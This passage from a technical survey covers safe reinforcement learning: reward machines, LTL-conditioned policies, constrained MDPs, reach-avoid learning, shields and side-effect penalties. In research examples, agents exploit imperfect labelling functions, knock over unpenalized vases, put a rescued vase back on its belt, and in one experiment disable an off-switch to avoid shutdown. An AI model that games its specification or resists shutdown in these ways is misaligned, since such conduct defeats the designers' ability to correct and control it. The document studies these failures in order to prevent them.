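| u₁ | C | failed | 0 |
| u₁ | A or anywhere else | u₁ | 0 |

"Done" and "failed" are terminal states, which end the episode. If the robot visits B, then A, then B again, it receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The two visits to B have different rewards because the machine is in a different state each time. The policy receives both the robot's state and the machine's state, so it can also turn the right way in the corridor.

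The learner can use the machine to learn faster. When the robot enters B while the machine is in u₀, it receives no reward, but the algorithm can compute that the same step would have earned a reward of 1 in u₁. The algorithm also stores this second version, much as hindsight relabelling stores a step with a different goal.

In this machine, "never C" applies only until the robot reaches B, because the episode ends there. To extend the rule, the designer can let the episode continue after B and add a transition to "failed" if the robot then enters C. But the robot has already collected its reward by then, so entering C doesn't reduce its total reward unless the designer also adds a penalty.

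Even before B, the learner may risk violating "never C" to save time. Suppose a shortcut takes 10 steps but carries a 5% risk of straying into the packing hall, and a safe route takes 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shortcut is worth 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.86 and the safe route 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so the learner prefers the shortcut. How much risk it accepts for a shorter route depends on the discount factor.

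A reward machine can express any reward that depends on the history only through a finite set of regular expressions, which describe patterns in sequences. It cannot count without limit, so, for example, it cannot give the robot a reward proportional to the total number of times the robot has visited a room.

### Policies for formulas they have not met

A policy trained for one reward machine is of little use for another task. If the robot must now go to B before A, it has to be retrained. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* that even changing the items a warehouse robot must collect requires retraining. Several groups have therefore trained a single policy that takes an LTL formula as input and can follow formulas not used in training.

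*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula to the policy through a neural network that processes it as a tree of operators. After each step, the method uses Bacchus and Kabanza's formula progression to replace the formula with what remains to be done, so the formula itself serves as the memory. The robot's task is ¬C U (A ∧ (¬C U B)). After the robot visits A, ¬C U B remains, and after it visits B, the formula becomes TRUE. Visiting C before the task is complete makes the formula FALSE. Vaezipoor and colleagues tested the method on sets of up to about 10³⁹ different tasks.

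The agent receives its reward when the formula becomes TRUE. This works for "sometime p" but not for "always p". As long as p holds, the formula remains "always p", so the agent would never receive a reward for keeping p true.

Qiu and colleagues (2023) built their method on goal-reaching skills. As *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) describes it, the agent first learns to make each proposition true separately. Given a formula, the method then searches the formula's Büchi automaton for a sequence of propositions to achieve in order. It was the first method of its kind to handle goals that never end, such as visiting two rooms again and again.

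Its weakness is that each skill optimizes only for its own proposition. If there are two weighing stations, the robot goes to the nearer one, even if the other is right beside the cold room. This can make the task impossible, not just slower. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that achieves its first subgoal by entering a room whose door locks behind it.

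### DeepLTL: what to reach and what to avoid

Jackermeier and Abate convert a formula into sequences that list what to reach and what to avoid at each stage. Their method, DeepLTL, follows these steps:

1. It translates the formula into a Büchi automaton and finds every path that leads to a loop through an accepting state.
2. For each stage of a path, it lists the combinations of propositions that move the automaton forward and those that would take it off the path.
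3. A learned value function estimates how likely and how quickly the agent is to complete each sequence from its current state.
4. The policy follows the sequence with the highest estimate, and the method chooses again whenever the automaton changes state.

The warehouse task has one sequence: reach A while avoiding C, then reach B while avoiding C. If the robot could use either of two cold rooms, there would be two sequences, and the robot could choose the room farther from the packing hall.

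The agent trains on random sequences rather than formulas. It receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence. If it makes something true that it should avoid, it receives −1 and the episode ends.

For ◇□p, which means that p is always true from some moment on, the agent has an extra action that marks this moment without changing the environment. If p fails afterwards, the automaton can no longer accept the trace, so the agent has a reason to delay the action until it can keep p true.

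Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL in three simulated environments. LetterWorld is a 7 × 7 grid with twelve letters, each in two places. In ZoneEnv, a robot with a distance sensor drives among eight circular zones of four colours. FlatWorld has coloured regions that overlap, so several propositions can be true at once. These are the average success rates on the 16 complex tasks that an agent can complete in finite time:

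| Environment | LTL2Action | Qiu and colleagues | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld (5 tasks) | 62% | 94% | 99% |
| ZoneEnv (6 tasks) | 62% | 87% | 93% |
| FlatWorld (5 tasks) | 59% | 58% | 97% |

In another ZoneEnv test, one of two permitted targets was hard to reach without crossing a forbidden blue zone. DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6% of episodes, LTL2Action in 50.2% and the method of Qiu and colleagues in 9.2%. Qiu and colleagues' method accounts for what to avoid only while carrying out its plan, and its plan led to the harder target.

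Jackermeier and Abate also measured how long the robot stays at its goal, which the goal-reaching benchmarks in the previous section did not. When told to reach the blue zone and remain there, DeepLTL's robot stayed for 563 steps on average, compared with 266 for the method of Qiu and colleagues. The comparison is not quite even, because the count starts when DeepLTL's agent takes the extra action, but for the other method it starts when the robot first enters the zone.

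### Successors in 2026

DeepLTL's lists of combinations can become long. With four propositions a, b, c and d, the condition "a but not c" corresponds to four combinations: {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. In a 2026 paper, Jackermeier and colleagues introduced StructLTL, which gives the policy the formula a ∧ ¬c instead. StructLTL also lets later stages of the sequence influence how the policy approaches the current one.

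In one test environment, all green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one. On the three tasks designed to require the robot to anticipate this, StructLTL succeeded in 92% to 94% of episodes and DeepLTL in 78% to 89%. GenZ-LTL, a 2025 method that pursues one subgoal at a time, succeeded in 49% to 65%.

Another environment is a simulated warehouse with crates and vases. One task is to pick up a crate and place it in region B without putting it down on the way. StructLTL succeeded in 95% of episodes and DeepLTL in 67%. On one of the ten finite warehouse tasks, however, DeepLTL did better, succeeding in 88% of episodes compared with 80% for StructLTL. The largest differences appeared when the agents had trained on combinations of at most two conditions and then had to satisfy three at once. On six such tasks, StructLTL's success rates ranged from 77% to 97% and DeepLTL's from 4% to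 78%.

DeepLTL has to build the whole automaton and list its accepting paths before the agent starts, which is too slow for complicated formulas. Abate and colleagues build only the automaton states that the agent reaches, and label each with formulas that describe what remains to be done. For a recurring goal such as □◇A, the remaining formula never changes, so progression alone cannot show whether the agent is still visiting A. They therefore track a second formula, ◇A, which starts again each time the agent fulfils it. They report success on specifications that were too complex for earlier methods.

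*SpecMAGIC* (2026) extends the approach to several agents. A central planner divides an unfamiliar formula into subtasks, each with something to reach and something to avoid, and the agents carry them out with separate policies. This planner may become a bottleneck as the number of agents grows.

### Which formulas an agent can learn with a guarantee

These success rates come from particular environments. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, asked when a learner can have a guarantee that holds in every environment. The guarantee is that after a finite amount of practice, the learner has, with high probability, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is close to the best possible. The amount of practice may grow with the desired accuracy and confidence and with the number of states and actions, but must not depend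 on the environment's unknown probabilities.

They prove that such a guarantee is possible exactly for *finitary* formulas. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number H, the first H steps always determine whether it is true. For example, "p for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but "always p" and "sometime p" are not, because no finite trace can confirm the first or refute the second.

To see why "always p" fails, suppose the cold room has two unmarked buttons and the robot must press one at every step. Each press of the good button has a small probability x of permanently locking the cooler on, and each press of the bad button has the same probability of permanently breaking it. Otherwise, the press has no effect. The goal is that the cooler never breaks. A robot that always presses the good button is certain to succeed, and one that always presses the bad button is certain to fail eventually.

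The robot may practise first, with a fresh cooler whenever it wants one. If N practice presses have no effect, it has learnt nothing about which button is which, and can only guess. This happens with probability (1 − x)ᴺ. To choose the wrong button with a probability of at most δ, the robot therefore needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − x)

For δ = 10%, that is 161 presses if x is 1%, 1,609 if x is 0.1%, and about 1.6 million if x is one in a million. Because the robot does not know x, no fixed number of presses is enough.

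Now suppose the goal is that the cooler does not break during the next 100 steps. If x is one in a million, even the bad button breaks the cooler with a probability of only 0.01%, so choosing the wrong button hardly matters. If x is large enough to matter, the danger will probably show up during practice. About 16,000 presses are enough to come within one percentage point of the best policy with 90% confidence, whatever x is. Without a time limit, a danger can be too rare to show up during practice and still be certain to occur eventually.

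The theorem concerns the worst case, and does not imply that learners usually fail. Yang and colleagues note that a guarantee is possible if the designer knows a lower limit on the environment's probabilities. For the buttons, knowing that x is at least 0.1% would be enough. But this is hardest to know for rare accidents. In the team's experiments with published algorithms, the practice needed rose steeply as the decisive event became rarer.

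### What the substitutes give up

A designer can replace "always p" with a goal that is easier to learn, such as "p for the next 100 steps". The agent then has no reason to prevent a failure at step 101, and it may cause one if that helps with something else.

Discounting removes the sharp cutoff but gives distant failures very little weight. Suppose the robot receives 1 for every step with a working cooler, the discount factor is 0.99, and x is one in a million. Pressing the good button forever has an expected discounted return of 100, compared with 99.99 for the bad one. The learner would need extremely accurate estimates to tell them apart, even though the first policy is certain to satisfy "always p" and the second is certain to violate it.

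Discounting can favour the less reliable of two policies. Jackermeier and Abate describe one policy that always visits an accepting state every second step, and another that visits one every step but has a 1% chance of getting stuck in a dead end. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first has a value of 5.26 and the second 9.9.

In 2023, Cameron Voloshin and colleagues proposed *eventual discounting*, which corrects this by basing the discount on the number of accepting visits so far instead of the number of steps. The two policies then have values of 9 and 8.91, which ranks them correctly. But a robot that needs ten thousand steps to reach an accepting state scores as well as one that needs ten. Jackermeier and Abate therefore kept ordinary discounting for DeepLTL and accepted that the robot might satisfy the formula slightly less often.

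*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) groups several such substitutes under the name "LTL-in-the-limit". Each has adjustable settings, and its best policy is also best for the original formula only as those settings approach a limit that no training run can reach. For some of these methods, a finite setting is enough, but Yang and colleagues point out that this setting depends on the environment's unknown probabilities.

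Another substitute, geometric LTL, gives every temporal operator a random expiry time. "Always p" then means "p until the expiry time", much like the random inspection in the previous section. Alternatively, an algorithm can practise for a fixed time and report how far its policy might be from the best one. In the worst case it reports a gap of 100 percentage points, which is uninformative because no policy can be further than that from the best one.

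### The vocabulary and its detectors

A formula can refer only to propositions that the designer has defined. In an example from Toro Icarte and colleagues, a robot must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. Their vocabulary includes a proposition for stepping on a decoration, so the reward machine can end the episode without a reward if the robot steps on one. It has no proposition for a wet floor, so no formula over this vocabulary could prohibit spilling coffee, and a robot that spills some on the way still earns the full reward.

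Reward machines, DeepLTL and StructLTL also rely on a labelling function, supplied by the designer, to detect which propositions are true. Their guarantees and success rates concern the labels this function produces. In a simulator, the function can compare coordinates. In a real warehouse, it might have to recognise from a camera image whether the robot is in the packing hall. If it registers only the position of the robot's base, the robot can swing a crate through the hall's doorway while the reward machine stays in u₁, and still receive its reward at B. If it sometimes labels driving past A as a visit, the robot may learn to drive past A instead of visiting it, because that is quicker.

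The designer can add propositions and detectors for more kinds of harm, but this makes learning harder. Jackermeier and Abate increased the number of FlatWorld regions, each with its own proposition, from 8 to 20. Success rates generally fell and varied more between training runs, because some policies never learned to reach certain regions reliably and failed every task that required one of them.

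## Limits added to a learned goal-reaching policy

A learner with a reward machine may risk entering the packing hall to save time, and the discount factor determines how much risk it takes. To control this risk directly, a designer can score violations separately from the goal.

### A budget for expected cost

The usual formalism is the *constrained Markov decision process*. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studies a controller that must minimise one cost while keeping other costs within fixed limits. In reinforcement learning, the main objective is usually a reward r to maximise. Each step also has a cost c, and the designer sets a budget d:

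maximise E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d

E stands for the average over episodes. Suppose the cost is 1 each time the robot enters the packing hall, and d = 0.1. The robot may then enter the hall ten times in 100 episodes, either once in every tenth episode or all ten times in one episode. Only d = 0 means "never", because costs cannot be negative and their average is zero only if the probability of an entry is zero.

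Discounting the costs weakens the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99, an entry at step 230 counts for slightly less than 0.1, so a robot that enters the hall once every episode stays within the budget if it waits until then.

A stricter version applies the limit to every run instead of to the average over runs. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* compares the two for costs averaged over time and finds that they allow different policies in many problems. For example, suppose a robot picks at random between two endless patrols, one that never enters the hall and one that enters it every fifth step. The expected cost is 0.1 per step, but half of all runs have a cost of 0.2 per step. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention other versions, such as a limit on the average cost of the worst few episodes or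 a separate limit for every state.

### A price, a budget and a hard limit

Suppose the robot can take a shortcut past the packing hall or a detour. Per episode, the shortcut has an average return of 10 and 0.4 entries into the hall, while the detour has a return of 8 and no entries. A designer can combine the goal and the limit in three ways.

**A penalty in the reward** subtracts a fixed amount λ for each entry. The shortcut is then worth 10 − 0.4λ, so the agent takes it if λ is below 5 and the detour if λ is above 5. Ray and colleagues object that a designer cannot work out in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing useful.

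**A budget with a Lagrange multiplier.** Here λ is again a price per entry, but the algorithm adjusts it during training. It looks for the policy that maximises, and the λ ≥ 0 that minimises,

return − λ(cost − d)

The algorithm raises λ while the average cost is above the budget and lowers it while the cost is below. With d = 0.1, λ ideally settles at 5, where both routes are equally good. The best policy randomly takes the shortcut in a quarter of episodes, which gives an average of 0.1 entries and a return of 8.5 per episode.

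**A hard reach-avoid problem.** The robot must reach the target without entering the hall on the way. Only the detour satisfies this condition.

Now suppose fast deliveries become more valuable, so the shortcut's return rises to 20, and the designer retrains the robot:

| Method | Shortcut's return is 10 | Shortcut's return is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 6 per entry | detour, no entries | shortcut, 0.4 entries |
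| Budget of 0.1 entries | both routes, 0.1 entries | both routes, 0.1 entries |
| Reach-avoid | detour, no entries | detour, no entries |

To keep the robot within its budget, the multiplier has to rise from 5 to 30.

### Learning a reach-avoid value

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the usual sum of rewards with a value that represents the reach-avoid condition exactly. This value depends on two functions of the state. The target distance l(s) is positive outside the target and zero or negative inside it. The safety margin g(s) is positive in the forbidden region and zero or negative elsewhere. Each moment of a trace gets a number, which is the larger of the current target distance and the highest safety margin so far. The trace's score is the smallest of these numbers.

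The best achievable score from state s satisfies the recursion

V(s) = max{ g(s), min{ l(s), minₐ V(s′) } }

where s′ is the state after action a. The robot can reach the target without first entering the forbidden region exactly when V(s) ≤ 0. For the two routes, with distances in metres and V calculated backwards along each route, the numbers might be:

| Route | Target distance l | Safety margin g | V |
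|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut through a corner of the hall | 3, 2, 1, −0.5 | −2, 0.5, −1, −2 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Detour | 3, 3, 2, 1, −0.5 | −2, −1, −1, −1, −2 | −0.5 throughout |

On the shortcut, nothing after the second state can offset its positive margin, not even reaching the goal. Once the robot has left the hall, V is negative again because it depends only on what can still happen.

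This recursion does not guarantee that repeated updates converge, so Hsu and colleagues add a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ) max{ l(s), g(s) } + γ max{ g(s), min{ l(s), minₐ V(s′) } }

The exact solution provably never classifies a hopeless state as safe and misses fewer good states as γ approaches 1. Neural networks only approximate this solution. In a simulated lunar landing task, the network had a false-success rate of 20%, where a false success is a state from which the network predicted success but the learned policy failed.

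Hsu and colleagues also compared their method with an ordinary learner that was rewarded for reaching the target and penalized for collisions. On a simple map, the ordinary learner did well only with a suitable penalty, and its paths often ran close to the obstacles. They used γ = 0.95 for the ordinary learner and 0.9999 for their own, which may explain part of the difference.

Reaching and avoiding have to be solved together, because from some states the robot can reach the cold room or stay out of the hall, but not both. From other states, it cannot stay out of the hall forever but can reach the cold room before entering it. This second group counts as successes because the robot only has to avoid the hall until it arrives.

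### Staying at the target

So and Fan (2023) pose a stricter problem, *stabilise-avoid*, in *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The distance to the target must shrink to zero and stay there in the limit, and the system must never enter the forbidden region, even after arrival. In LTL this is roughly ◇□p ∧ □¬c, where p means being at the target and c means being in the forbidden region.

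In one example, an object on a line must reach position 1, at any speed. The controller that minimises arrival time makes the object overshoot and then swing back and forth forever, while the stabilising controller brings it there later and keeps it there. Minimising arrival time and stabilising give similar results if the target contains only states where the system can rest. Otherwise, the stabilising controller must find a part of the target where it can keep the system, which an earlier section described as a greatest fixpoint.

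So and Fan use a cost that is zero in the target and positive outside it, and add it up without discounting. A controller that keeps leaving the target by the same distance therefore has an infinite total cost. They avoid a Lagrange multiplier because, with a limit of zero violations, training can only push the multiplier up, and large values make learning unstable. Instead, they introduce a budget z for the total cost and look for the smallest z for which some policy satisfies

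max{ worst safety margin, total cost − z } ≤ 0

The paper reports that, in simulations that included an F-16 fighter jet with 17 state variables, its method was at least as safe as earlier methods and improved stability tenfold.

### Goal success and failures together

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was an early benchmark for constrained learning. Simulated robots move to a series of positions, press buttons or push a box among hazards. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost, and Ray and colleagues set a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Across 18 environments, adding a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, a standard learning algorithm, reduced the cost above the limit by 97% but kept only 24% of the return. Constrained Policy Optimization, which recalculates its penalty at every update, kept 78% of the return but reduced the excess cost by only 41%.

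These results are old, but *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses a limit of 25 on similar tasks. A robot can therefore spend 2.5% of its time in hazards and satisfy the constraint.

*Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests goal-conditioned policies on twelve tasks in which a failure (a fall or entry into a hazard, depending on the task) ends the episode. It compares ordinary contrastive learning, which trains on later states from the same recording, with a corrected version, Safe-CRL. If the robot falls after five steps, the ordinary algorithm draws later states only from the steps before the fall and gives them as much weight as it would give a long, safe future.

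Safe-CRL gives short recordings less weight. It also estimates Z, the probability that the robot has not failed by a randomly chosen time, and adds log Z to each action's score. If two actions lead to the same places before any failure, but Z is 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other, the added term makes the safer action score higher by log 3.

Li and colleagues report how often the robot reaches its goal, how long it stays there and how long it survives, out of 1,000 steps. The last column follows from the average survival time. For example, an average of 911 steps means that at least 8% of episodes ended early.

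| Task and method | Reached goal | Steps at goal | Steps survived | Episodes ending in failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, open ground: ordinary | 87% | 277 | 422 | at least 57% |
| Same task: Safe-CRL | 81% | 684 | 911 | at least 8% |
| Four-legged robot, large pitfall course: ordinary | 73% | 117 | 295 | at least 70% |
| Same task: Safe-CRL | 63% | 452 | 821 | at least 17% |
| Humanoid, large pitfall course: ordinary | 31% | 8 | 112 | at least 88% |
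| Same task: Safe-CRL | 67% | 474 | 647 | at least 35% |

On average across all twelve tasks, Safe-CRL survived longer and spent more time at the goal than the ordinary method, but it reached the goal less often in five of them. A benchmark that counted only arrivals would rank the ordinary method first on the two four-legged tasks. With Safe-CRL, the humanoid still failed in more than a third of episodes on the pitfall course.

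*Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning* (Weihing and Eivazi, 2026) reports that one robot arm's success rate at reaching fell from 96.1% to 86.8% when it also had to avoid fixed obstacles. For a second arm, the rate fell from 98.8% to 95.2%.

### Shields

A *shield* is a separate program that checks each proposed action and replaces any that would lead out of a safe set. In Hsu and colleagues' version, the shield simulates the proposed action followed by the learned reach-avoid policy. If the simulated robot reaches the target safely, the real robot may perform the action. Otherwise, the reach-avoid policy takes over. This method requires an accurate simulator, a known forbidden region, and a starting state from which the reach-avoid policy succeeds. These requirements are hard to meet when designers chose learning because they had no good model. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented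 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that instead learns a filter without direct access to the environment's dynamics. On a pole-balancing task and a simulated walker, this method reduced failures during training at least 100-fold compared with established safe-learning methods.

### Separate limits or a single objective?

Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements should be separate from the task. They point out that such requirements usually have a threshold below which reducing unsafe behavior further brings no useful benefit, yet a policy trained with a penalty still gains reward for doing so. They also expect limits to transfer between tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another. Separating safety from the task matters for a goal-conditioned policy because a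 penalty large enough to deter unsafe behavior on one delivery may be too small on a more valuable one.

A defender of a single objective can reply that a budget also implies a trade-off rate. In the warehouse example, reducing the budget from 0.1 to 0.05 entries lowers the best return from 8.5 to 8.25. Keeping the larger budget therefore means accepting 0.05 more entries for 0.25 more return. This ratio, 5 units of return per entry, equals the multiplier. Such a ratio is hard to interpret, according to So and Fan, when the cost and the constraint have no common unit.

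The reply is correct for a fixed task, but the two methods behave differently when the task changes. If the penalty is fixed, the number of entries changes, whereas a fixed budget means that the penalty per entry changes. A penalty suits an owner who knows what each scratch on the floor costs to repair, while a budget suits one who must keep accidents below a certain rate. Neither method adjusts the policy after training, so if more people start working near the shortcut, the robot may exceed its budget.

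Hard limits can also make a goal unreachable. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that no policy can reach the goal safely if forbidden areas block every path to it. An owner who would accept a rare entry in that case needs a penalty for entering, as with PDDL3's preferences, or a less strict limit.

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, propose minimising a cost such as battery use, subject to the limit that the agent must reach the target safely with probability at least p. From states where no policy can achieve this probability, the agent instead tries to make success as likely as possible. In tests on a simulated hopping robot with noisy actions, the robot hardly moved when p was 0. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost. Between 0.8 and 1, the cost rose sharply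 while the success rate barely improved.

Safe-CRL has no budget, and its results show that a single objective can be enough when a failure also stops the robot from pursuing its goal. A robot that falls loses time at its goal, so learning to stay there includes learning not to fall. But a robot that frightens a worker in the packing hall can carry on with its delivery, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly cover safety costs that do not end the episode.

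Ray and colleagues also discuss the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want, because somebody still has to write the cost function. They answer that an algorithm could learn cost functions from human data, as it can learn rewards. Constraints only cover what the cost function penalizes. In the easier version of their benchmark's navigation task, for example, the cost function doesn't penalize hitting a vase, so a robot can knock it over and still satisfy every constraint.

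## 2016 to 2026: penalties for side effects that nobody listed

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can penalize that, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone can list every possible disruption.

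They compare this difficulty with the frame problem, but the STRIPS assumption does not help, because it concerns what an action leaves unchanged, not what an agent *should* leave unchanged. Weld and Etzioni's rules do not help either, because somebody has to write each one.

Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested a general penalty for changing the environment. Knocking over furniture is bad in many different tasks, so one penalty might work for all of them. They also expected side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of a room may reflect what people want. But the simplest version, a penalty for the distance between the current state and the initial one, would make the agent resist all change, including changes made by people. The penalty would also depend on how the designer represents the state. A spinning fan, for example, could count as constant or as always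 changing.

### Two penalties in a six-cell room

Suppose a robot moves between six cells:

| start | vase | goal |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | **B** | **C** |

At each step the robot can wait or move to a neighbouring cell, but not diagonally. If it enters the vase's cell, the vase breaks permanently. The short route to the goal takes two moves and breaks the vase, while the detour through A, B and C takes four. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 per move, the short route scores 0.8 and the detour 0.6, so it breaks the vase.

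Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty β · d(s; s′) from the reward at each step. Here s is the state after the robot's action, s′ is a *baseline* state for comparison, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss of access to all possible states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max{ R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 }

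|S| is the number of states, and R(s; x) is the reachability of state x from state s. In the simplest version, this is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from s to x. A discounted version also takes into account how long that would take.

The room has eleven states, five with an intact vase and six with a broken one. The baseline is the state that would have resulted from waiting. When the robot enters the vase's cell, it loses access to the five states with an intact vase, so the formula, which does not mention the vase, gives a penalty of 5/11, or about 0.45. Every other move leaves the same states reachable, so its penalty is 0. The short route is now worth 0.8 − 0.45β, and the robot prefers the detour if β is greater than 0.44.

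Earlier methods penalised an agent only for making one state unreachable, usually the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues object that this penalty is the same for breaking one vase or a hundred, so an agent that has to break something for its task, such as eggs for an omelette, has no reason to avoid breaking other things.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent learns a value Qᵢ for each. The reward for action a in state s becomes

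R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, wait)

Suppose the room has two auxiliary rewards, one point for each step with an intact vase and one for each step that the robot spends in C. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting at the start keeps a value of 10 for the first reward, while stepping onto the vase leaves a value of 1. The complete calculation is:

| Move | Change in value, "vase intact" | Change in value, "robot in C" | Sum of values if it waits | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
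|---|---|---|---|---|
| start → vase | 9 | 0.73 | 16.56 | 0.59 |
| vase → goal | 0 | 0.81 | 7.29 | 0.11 |
| start → A | 0 | 0.73 | 16.56 | 0.04 |
| A → B | 0 | 0.81 | 17.29 | 0.05 |
| B → C | 0 | 0.90 | 18.10 | 0.05 |
| C → goal | 0 | 0.90 | 20.00 | 0.05 |

The short route has a total penalty of 0.70λ and the detour 0.19λ. The robot takes the detour if λ is between about 0.4 and 3.2. Below that range it breaks the vase, and above it the robot does not move, because the penalty for even harmless moves exceeds the value of reaching the goal.

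The result depends on the auxiliary rewards. If "robot in C" were the only one, the penalty would be 0.22λ for the short route and 0.42λ for the detour, so it would favour breaking the vase. Turner and colleagues use reward functions that assign a random reward to every state, so they do not need to know about the vase. If the discount factor is close to 1, the value under such a function depends mainly on the best state the robot can still reach. In this room, the probability that the vase is intact in the best of the eleven states is 5/11. With five random functions, there is about a 95% chance that breaking the vase makes the best state unreachable for at least one of them. Turner and colleagues also found in their experiments that five functions were enough.

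### What would have happened otherwise

The baseline in these calculations was waiting for one step. Krakovna and colleagues compare it with two alternatives, and each of the three can cause behaviour that nobody wants:

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Possible bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the state at the start of the task | blocking changes made by others |
| Inaction | the state if the agent had never acted | undoing the achieved goal |
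| Stepwise inaction | the state if the agent had skipped its last action | leaving delayed harm to take its course |

One experiment simulated a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the states with uneaten sushi are unreachable. When the penalty used the starting state as its baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt on its way to an unrelated goal.

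For the second, Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the inaction baseline counts an intact vase as a side effect. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which they call *offsetting*. This did not occur with the version of relative reachability that ignores travel time. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so under that version there was no penalty to offset.

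Stepwise inaction removes the incentive to offset, because the agent is penalized for each action only once. But it can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole after that step, and by the time it lands, doing nothing would not have saved it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing further, first after taking the action and then after waiting instead, and compare the two futures.

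This still misses some harm. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must open its front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase and breaks it. The agent receives a penalty for this predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it shuts the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to shut the door.

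The 2020 paper therefore recommends comparing outcomes with inaction from the start, although the 2018 paper had favoured the stepwise version. The comparison is then always with a house where the vase is intact, so the agent shuts the door. To prevent harmful offsetting, the paper relies on the task reward. If the agent earns a reward in every state where the vase is off the belt, it has a reason to keep the vase off. The designer of the crate delivery faced the same choice about which states to reward. This choice matters more when there is a penalty for side effects, because the penalty can give the agent a reason to take the crate out again.

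Doing nothing is also hard to define. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) warn in *SafeLife 1.0* that an agent comparing itself with a do-nothing baseline might let go of the steering wheel to cause as little disruption as possible.

Designers must also choose whether to penalise only losses in ability or changes in either direction. Turner and colleagues tested this with an agent that would be switched off before it could reach its goal unless it disabled an off-switch. Penalising only losses did not stop the agent from disabling the switch, because staying on increased what it could achieve. Penalising changes in either direction did, provided that the agent simulated the consequences several steps ahead. Their full method also avoided the unwanted behaviour in four other small grids, including one with a sushi-like interference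 problem and one with the vase on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also discourages improvements that people want.

### Rewarding the agent for future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues based their 2020 method on a reason for minding side effects: somebody may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. Someone who wants to put flowers in the vase needs it intact. The agent receives an extra reward

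β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · γ^Nᵢ(s)

where F(i) is the probability of future task i and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to complete it from state s. The formula is for a deterministic world. The factor D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, as if the task could end after any step. By default, every state is an equally likely future goal.

In the six-cell room, with γ close to 1, the robot can still reach all eleven possible goals after the detour but only six after the short route. The extra reward at the end of the task is therefore about β for the detour and 6β/11 for the short route. The difference is 5β/11, the same as the penalty for relative reachability.

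On its own, this reward would encourage the agent to save the sushi for a future task. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a second agent that starts from the baseline state and attempts the same future task. The first agent earns the extra reward only when both have finished, so the exponent becomes the larger of their two step counts. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the second agent can never finish a task that needs it, and the first gains nothing by taking it. The researchers prove that this removes every incentive to interfere in deterministic worlds, but they have no practical solution outside simulators for worlds that involve chance. If a visitor knocks over a vase on 10% of visits, for example, the agent should let that happen but not break the vase itself on the other visits.

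Their experiments included a room where the agent had to push a box aside without wedging it in a corner, and two puzzles where it had to collect coins among two or three boxes. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode:

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
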